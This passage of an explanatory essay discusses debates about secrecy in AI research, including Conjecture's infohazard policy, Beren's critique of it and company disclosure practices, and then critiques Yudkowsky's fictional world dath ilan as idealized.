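OpenAI had already published the general method and announced that it worked. In August two graduate students released their own version, which they said anyone could reproduce with about $50,000 of computing. So the staged release gave people some time to prepare, but it couldn't have kept GPT-2 from anyone determined to get it.

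Connor Leahy, then an undergraduate, also partially replicated GPT-2 and put off releasing his version because of safety concerns. He later co-founded Conjecture, a London startup that works on alignment.

### Conjecture's secrecy policy

Conjecture published its internal policy on information hazards in July 2022, hoping that other organizations would copy it. The policy covers anything that might speed up AGI, including even Conjecture's interest in a technique somebody else has published. Every project is secret (known only to people on a written list), private (open to certain groups) or public (open to anyone).

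Conjecture justified the lists with a calculation. If each of 30 employees has a 95 percent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is only 21 percent. Even at 99 percent each, it is 74 percent. If only three people know a secret, the chance that all three keep it is 86 percent at 95 percent each.

Conjecture's policy acknowledges that keeping projects apart could isolate its employees, who were mostly young immigrants and socialized with one another by talking about work, and that isolated people are more likely to reveal secrets. It advises employees not to brag about their work, "especially to romantic interests". Anyone who leaks information on purpose loses their job.

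Everyone on a secret project has to agree before it can be opened to a wider group. This creates the unilateralist's curse in reverse, since one person's mistake can block a harmless release. If ten people each have an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly objecting, at least one will do so about 40 percent of the time. One reader noticed that this makes a secret harder to release as more people learn it, and suggested a less demanding rule.

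Leahy, as chief executive, was the only person with access to every secret. Another reader thought this would make it very hard for him to plan, because he could not discuss the whole picture with anyone. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, published anonymously by two people in June 2023, focused more on the other employees. It argued that employees who can't see most of the company's work can't judge its strategy or even tell whether it is adding to the danger. The critics also found Conjecture's new research plan hard to evaluate because the policy kept the details secret.

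Conjecture had published its policy hoping that other organizations would commit to similar ones, but by then none had publicly done so. Outsiders can't tell whether the policy kept anything dangerous out of circulation.

### The case against secrecy

*Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (Beren, 2023) is the best statement of the case against secrecy. Beren, who had worked at Conjecture, writes that he started out in favor of secrecy and changed his mind after seeing it in practice.

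His main complaint is that people who keep their ideas secret never find out that the ideas are bad. Several times, someone told him they had an idea that could greatly advance AI, and when he finally heard it, it had been in the published literature for years, with mixed results. They hadn't checked, because researching an idea they weren't going to use seemed pointless. Having a dangerous secret also makes you look clever and responsible, and nobody can prove you wrong without hearing it.

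Suppose 100 people each have an idea they consider dangerous, and only two of the ideas would work. If everyone keeps quiet, the two working ideas don't spread, but the other 98 people wrongly think they know how to build AGI and may plan around a danger that is mostly imaginary.

Keeping a wrong idea secret does little harm if the idea was only about making AI more powerful. The world loses nothing by not hearing it, and its inventor can work on something else. But the same habits of secrecy can spread to alignment research, where a wrong idea that nobody criticizes can waste years.

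Secrecy also keeps out newcomers. Some people propose sharing dangerous ideas only with a small group of trusted experts, but Beren doubts that such a group would produce most of the insights alignment needs. Einstein was a patent clerk when he published his early papers, and could not have done that work if a few professors had kept physics to themselves. AI companies have far more researchers than the alignment field and have traditionally built on one another's published work. If alignment researchers hide their work while everybody else shares, they fall further behind.

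When you tell a colleague that you can't explain something because it is too dangerous, you also tell them that you don't trust them with it. Leaders can use the same excuse to avoid questions or silence whistleblowers. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who thought that many government insiders considered publication a threat to national security because access to secrets was their main source of power.

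Beren would allow secrecy only with strong evidence that an idea makes AI substantially more powerful, works in real systems at scale, isn't already known, and has no use for safety. This would get rid of most false alarms. But to show that an idea works at scale, you have to build the thing you are worried about, and by then more people know about it. A small organization may not be able to afford the test. His standard suits ordinary improvements, where a mistake loses a few weeks, better than an idea that could bring AGI years closer.

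Secrecy also comes too late for most of the important ideas. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI described in 2020 how language models improve with size. The basic methods were therefore public by the time Conjecture wrote its policy. A small group could still hide its own improvements, but it couldn't stop others from discovering them independently.

### Why Yudkowsky went public

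In 2018, MIRI said it was "simply and only" trying to make progress on alignment, not to persuade anyone. In 2023, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide shutdown of advanced AI development in *Time* magazine, and by 2025 he and Soares had written a book for the general public. This public campaign seems at odds with dath ilan, his ideal society, where people never mention AI.

Most of the apparent contradiction disappears when you separate warnings about AI from methods for building it. MIRI's 2018 policy covered technical results, not the claim that AI might kill everyone, and MIRI explained its lack of outreach by saying that many other people were already doing it. Yudkowsky and Soares want everybody to hear the warning, but they still want to keep methods secret, and in their book they propose a ban on publishing more efficient ones.

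Dath ilan hides the warning too, but before anyone outside the project is trying to build AGI. Suppose a public warning prompts people to start ten new AGI projects. In dath ilan, these would be the only outside projects, so the warning could be a disaster. On Earth, if a hundred projects already exist, ten more add 10 percent to the danger, and the warning may win over millions of voters who could help shut down all 110.

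Earth also has nobody like the highest Keeper, who could get major technologies stopped without giving her reasons. An American president or Congress would have to explain to the public why they were closing some of the country's most valuable companies.

Yudkowsky already allowed for this in his 2014 fiction. The narrator of the confession speaks out when he arrives on Earth. He decides that his purpose must be to deal with our intelligence explosion, tries to win support, and is dismayed by how slowly it comes.

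So the two positions are consistent if the rule is to keep quiet while hardly anybody knows and speak up once the builders do. It is harder to say when Earth passed that point, and Yudkowsky may have hastened it. In February 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he thought Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had an obvious motive to tease a critic, but his account fits the attention hazard that Bostrom described, because someone who hears that a machine could take over the world may want to own it.

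This is a reason to regret some of the early publicity, but only a weak argument for silence now, because the people best placed to build AGI have already heard how powerful it could be.

### What companies keep secret in 2026

AI companies have become much more secretive since GPT-2, mostly about methods. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, training data, hardware or training method, citing competition and safety. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered, because a method that would help a reckless developer would also help a rival. The leading American companies still keep most of this information secret, while Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have published a good deal of it.

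Companies also use new models internally before releasing them, and sometimes don't release them at all. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research at first, partly to avoid speeding up the race. This delayed Claude's release but didn't prevent the race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Claude came out the following March.

People asking for more disclosure mostly want to know about risks. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for the right to warn the public about dangers without retaliation, while protecting trade secrets. In 2025, California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state, and send it summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. Developers can remove from what they publish trade secrets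 and anything that would endanger public safety. *AI 2040* goes much further, proposing to open up nearly all AI research.

A regulator who learns that an unreleased model helps people make biological weapons can act on that without publishing the instructions. The outside auditors that six American companies have agreed to hire could do something similar, if the companies show them enough. Dath ilan's Szilard also tells a few people she trusts, but auditors have an advantage over the Keepers because the public at least knows what auditors are supposed to check.

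Some secrets are easier to justify because they are temporary. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organizations because it was so good at finding security holes in software. Anthropic wanted them to fix the holes before attackers had a model that could find them too. Security researchers have long delayed publishing individual flaws for the same reason, often giving a software company 90 days to repair one. Such a secret has a clear purpose and a date when it should stop mattering, and afterward anyone can check whether the repairs were made in time.

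## Is dath ilan idealized or self-flattering?

Secrecy looks much easier in dath ilan than on Earth, partly because Yudkowsky made its people discreet and trustworthy. Many readers think he made them too good. Some accuse him of flattering himself or of assuming his institutions work. Others say dath ilani are too gifted to teach us anything, or that a whole planet shouldn't think like one man.

### A world full of its author

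One LessWrong reader had thought of dath ilan as a dream of how Earth might be if a few things had gone differently. The reader was sad to learn that the average person there is about as clever as Yudkowsky and shares many of his assumptions, and said it now felt more like "a Mary Sue world". A Mary Sue, named after the heroine of a 1973 parody of *Star Trek* fan fiction, is a character who stands in for the author and whom everyone in the story admires.

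Dath ilan can seem self-flattering because Yudkowsky has spent years trying to interest people in cryonics, prediction markets and his decision theory, and nearly everyone in dath ilan already accepts all three.

In Yudkowsky's defense, the 2014 confession was a joke at his own expense, since its narrator is an ordinary man who never had an original idea. But the narrator is ordinary only by the standards of a much better world, and his schooling makes him look brilliant on Earth. Yudkowsky also made fun of his long lectures when he announced *Project Lawful*, which he co-wrote as Iarwain. He recommended it to anyone who thought the rationality lectures in his Harry Potter fan fiction weren't long enough.

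A better reply is that anyone can invent a world like this. According to the Alignment Forum's *Medianworld*, you shift the whole range of human personalities until you are in the middle. Glowfic Wiki's *Selftopias (Trend)* dates the trend to 2021 and Yudkowsky's stories, though two other writers had invented a species along similar lines the year before. Glowfic Wiki's *Selftopias* lists several more worlds. In Swimmer963's Bicameral, most people have multiple personalities, divided into "Law" and "Chaos", and the world has an above-ground part for Law and an underground part for Chaos. One LessWrong reader likes to ask new acquaintances what sort of planet would have produced them as its average person.

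A median world doesn't have to be flattering. For example, *mechanism design of yet another median world* describes imaginary people who cooperate well but don't have much empathy, and who need religion to make them give to charity. Most of them plan to give through their wills, but many spend all their money before they die.

Yudkowsky is supposed to be about average in dath ilan, so his faults should be common there, and some of them are. Keltham, for example, talks so much that *Review Planecrash* complains of "polysyllabic word vomit". But dath ilani trust the Keepers more than most of us trust any expert, while Yudkowsky is famous for thinking he knows better than experts. A planet of people like him should have millions who refuse to take the Keepers' word for anything. Yudkowsky could answer that he only distrusts experts who have bad incentives, and that the Keepers have good ones.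 Still, it is convenient that this trait causes far fewer arguments in dath ilan than on Earth.

### "We're good at coordination"

In the 2021 question-and-answer session, Yudkowsky, in character, kept explaining away familiar social problems by saying that his people are good at coordination or economics. One reader thought this was almost "a weird form of bragging". The reader wrote that these problems still exist because they are hard, and that making them sound easy doesn't solve them. The reader didn't expect Yudkowsky to know the solutions, and would have preferred him to admit that he had no idea how dath ilan solves them.

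That answer would also have suited the character. Most people on Earth couldn't explain how a central bank controls inflation, and the visitor is supposed to be average.

Somebody replied that it is easier to describe what a complex system should achieve than to build one. For example, replacing amateur juries with expert detectives could send many innocent people to prison, because detectives rarely find out for certain who was guilty and so could become increasingly confident in meaningless clues. This difficulty explains why Yudkowsky left out the details, but it is also a good reason to want them, since a reform that sounds obvious may fail once you work out how it would operate.

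Another reader was more hopeful and asked people to imagine a world that had banned insurance. People there would be much worse off, and might find it hard to believe that a company would rebuild your house in return for a small yearly payment. We may be missing other inventions that are just as useful. This is a good reason to think a society could do better than ours, but it doesn't show that any particular invention in dath ilan would work.

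The voting system in *Project Lawful* is easier to judge because Keltham explains its rules, so readers can look for ways to cheat. *mechanism design of yet another median world* expresses doubt that any system which gives votes unequal weight can be stable if people can trade them. In dath ilan, a Delegate's votes count for less after the first 200. Suppose each extra vote counts for half. A Delegate with 400 votes then has the influence of 300. If she gets half her voters to choose her brother, who does whatever she says, she has the influence of 400. Her voters might not mind, since they now have two people to talk to, but the rule hasn't limited her power.

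A commenter on *Review Planecrash* found a similar problem with the Shapley value, the formula Keltham uses to divide joint gains. In the commenter's parody, Cheliax accepts the formula, then mentions that a devil can veto the deal. Since the project now needs all three, each gets a third. The devil turns out to belong to a very large committee whose members can all veto the deal. If a project is worth a million diamonds and *n* parties must all agree, each gets 1,000,000 / *n*.

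| Devils with a veto | Keltham gets | Cheliax and the devils get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 1 | 333,333 | 666,667 |
| 8 | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| 98 | 10,000 | 990,000 |

Keltham could refuse to count anyone who contributes only permission, but he would need a rule for telling such people from real partners, and the commenter didn't know of one.

Another commenter questioned the plan to overthrow a tyrant on an obvious date, such as a solar eclipse, because the tyrant could predict the eclipse too and have the army ready. Somebody replied that most oppressive governments can't hold out once the population rises up, and that soldiers often join in, as they did in Russia in February 1917. But in Beijing in 1989, crowds blocked the first troops who came to clear the protesters, and two weeks later the army came back and shot its way in.

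Dath ilan might have an answer to each of these objections. Readers could raise them only because Keltham had explained how things work. A claim like "we're good at economics" would have been too vague for anyone to find a loophole in it. The stories explain only part of the AGI policy. The highest Keeper says what she wants, including surveillance and a huge secret project, but readers learn very little about how anyone runs them.

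### An average IQ of 143

Only about one person in 500 on Earth reaches dath ilan's average IQ. If dath ilan's scores are as spread out as ours, only about 2 million of its billion people are at or below our average. Yudkowsky and Ravid say the high average is why the population is so small, since people this clever and cooperative could reach our level of technology with fewer inventors.

Nobody in the stories says how many generations of subsidized births this took, but we can estimate it with the breeder's equation, *R* = *h*²*S*. *S* is how far the average parent is above the population's average, counting each parent once per child. The heritability, *h*², is the share of that advantage that children inherit, and *R* is the gain per generation. The table assumes that dath ilan's average started at 100, that *h*² is one half, and that a generation lasts 30 years.

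| Who has more children | Gain per generation | Generations to reach 143 | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The top tenth have twice as many as everyone else | 1.2 points | 36 | 1,080 |
| The top half have twice as many as the bottom half | 2.0 points | 22 | 660 |
| The top tenth have five times as many as everyone else | 3.8 points | 12 | 360 |

These figures are rough, and the gains might slow as the average rises. But they suggest that dath ilan needed either about a thousand years or payments large enough to completely change family life.

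The policy is a form of eugenics, which means trying to improve a population by influencing who has children. On Earth, governments have often done this by force. American states sterilized more than 60,000 people in the 20th century, and Nazi Germany sterilized about 400,000. One LessWrong reader defended dath ilan by pointing out that Governance only pays smart and altruistic people to have more children, and doesn't prevent anyone else from having them.

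That is an enormous moral difference, but a government that pays only some parents still tells everyone else that it would rather have other people's children. Keltham wrongly concluded this about himself, and died before anyone could correct him. Governance also needs a way to measure altruism, and selfish people have a financial reason to fake it.

Besides payments, dath ilan has a social norm that sad people shouldn't have children. One reader of the 2021 session objected that many would ignore the norm, and that people who respected such norms would gradually disappear from the population. If obedience runs in families, the norm would select for disobedience. Ben Pace replied that culture could enforce it, since people on Earth often treat the severely disabled as though they won't have children, and many of them don't. But he agreed that we don't do this very ethically.

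Dath ilan's hidden history makes the policy harder to defend. If the program is older than the Great Screen, ordinary citizens can't look up how it began, so they can't check whether it was always voluntary.

The high average also makes dath ilan less useful as an example for us. Someone replied to the reader who had complained about a Mary Sue world by joking that Robert Heinlein's plan for the perfect revolution, in his novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, starts with living on the moon and then discovering a sentient computer.

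The disappointed reader later became a little fonder of dath ilan, after realizing that its people are clever because of a policy that Earth could have started centuries ago. This makes dath ilan more believable, but it doesn't help us deal with AGI, because even the fastest program in the table takes 360 years, and nobody seriously expects to have that long.

Some of dath ilan's institutions would work with less clever people. Estonia, for example, taxes land but not the buildings on it. Texas abolishes many of its state agencies on a set date unless the legislature renews them, which is close to dath ilan's rule that a regulation lapses if nobody takes it over. But no ordinary population could keep a secret among 2 million people for a century, or work out within an hour that somebody had altered its memories.

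### One man's taste

One reader of the 2021 session expected a world where everyone was an economist, but thought dath ilan was more like a world where everyone agreed with Yudkowsky about everything. Another said Yudkowsky tends to treat his own preferences as universal.

Dath ilan, for example, has only red lights along its walkways, and these go off for 45 minutes each night so that people can see the stars. On the winter solstice they stay off all night. This suits people who like stars better than people who have to walk home from a late shift. In early 2024, Yudkowsky and Ravid described these lighting rules as applying to the whole world. The later version of their entry limits them to "most cities" and adds that local governments vary. Homes in dath ilan are also movable, so people who dislike their city's rules can presumably take their house somewhere else.

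Making Yudkowsky the average person shifts the range of personalities without narrowing it, so dath ilani should disagree with each other about as much as we do. But a large enough shift would make some points of view almost disappear. Suppose Yudkowsky enjoys long arguments more than 99.4 percent of people do. Half the people on Earth enjoy them less than our average person does, but only about 6 in 1,000 dath ilani would, too few to win a vote on how long a debate should be.

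Yudkowsky asks for ideas on Twitter, but he chooses which ones to use, and his followers there are more likely than most people to share his tastes.

Invented worlds like dath ilan depend heavily on who writes them. In *mechanism design of yet another median world*, parents edit their children's genes so that the children never feel pain. People have their hair and teeth removed and wear replacements. Most cities are single buildings, and residents need a license and a psychiatric check to have their own computer there. Activists have sterilized nearly all wild animals to prevent suffering. The writer likes prediction markets and clever incentives as much as Yudkowsky does, but would tax natural resources instead of land value, and expects at least 10 to 20 percent of people to refuse cryonics.

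The writer also labels where the "value-dependent part" begins, so readers can tell practical proposals from personal taste. A similar label would be useful for dath ilan, where a rule about streetlights and a rule about elections both look like choices any sensible society would make.

Yudkowsky's way of arguing may encourage this. In *Review Planecrash*, L Rudolf L describes how Yudkowsky lists properties that any good answer should have, then points to a proof that only one answer has them all. For example, the Shapley value is the only rule for dividing gains that leaves nothing undivided, gives equal shares to people who contribute equally, gives nothing to people who add nothing, and gives the same result whether you divide the gains from two projects separately or together. If most questions were like that, well-educated people would eventually agree, and lasting disagreement would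 mean somebody had made a mistake.

L Rudolf L admires this philosophy but doubts that it is definitive. After writing his review, he said he had been reading Paul Feyerabend, who argued that science has never had one fixed method, and Isaiah Berlin, who thought that real goods such as liberty and equality can conflict and that there is no single correct way to balance them. L Rudolf L thinks most people consider too narrow a range of possible worldviews. Part of him finds Yudkowsky's too neat, though he wonders whether he just wants there to be something left to discover.

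If Berlin is right, two dath ilani could accept all the same theorems and still disagree about whether safety is worth losing their history. Then dath ilan should have lasting political divisions, but Keltham doesn't describe many. He even says that Civilization has declared "with nearly one voice" that it doesn't want to become a hivemind.

Nobody knows how well this agreement would hold up if dath ilan met a rival culture. One reader predicted that young dath ilani would find sex, drugs, rock and roll and Coca-Cola as tempting as young people in the Soviet Union did in the 1980s. Glowfic writers have written summits between characters from several authors' worlds, but Yudkowsky declared the one with dath ilani non-canonical, according to Glowfic Wiki. The best challenge comes from Carissa in *Project Lawful*, who learns dath ilan's techniques and still doesn't want its values to win. The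 challenge is probably stronger because lintamande, not Yudkowsky, wrote her.

Few people outside the rationalist community have criticized dath ilan, and L Rudolf L says that outsiders mostly fail to engage with Yudkowsky's philosophy. Most objections therefore come from people who enjoy his writing and may not notice the assumptions they share with him.

### Which charges matter for the argument?

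Vanity mainly makes the story less appealing. Whether regulations should lapse when nobody takes responsibility for them doesn't depend on whether the person suggesting it is vain. The charge of self-flattery matters more when readers have to rely on Yudkowsky's judgment, as with his estimate that dath ilan has a 97 percent chance of solving alignment. His opinion of people like himself must have affected that number.

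The missing mechanisms are a more serious problem. Anyone who argues that we should copy one of dath ilan's institutions should be able to explain how it works and what would stop people from cheating, because its success in the stories isn't enough. The voting system at least offers a starting point for that discussion, but most of the answers from 2021 don't.

The population's gifts and uniformity matter most for arguments about AGI. People on Earth disagree about how dangerous AGI is, and will keep disagreeing while companies build it. We can learn very little from dath ilan about persuading people who don't share our assumptions, because its leaders rarely have to persuade such people.

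But idealizing dath ilan doesn't weaken every argument that people base on it. If even a billion brilliant, cooperative people would need surveillance, secrecy and generations of research to survive AGI, our own chances look worse. The weak point in this argument is its assumption that alignment is hard, which Yudkowsky believed before he wrote the stories. Someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy could read *Project Lawful* and have no reason to change their mind.
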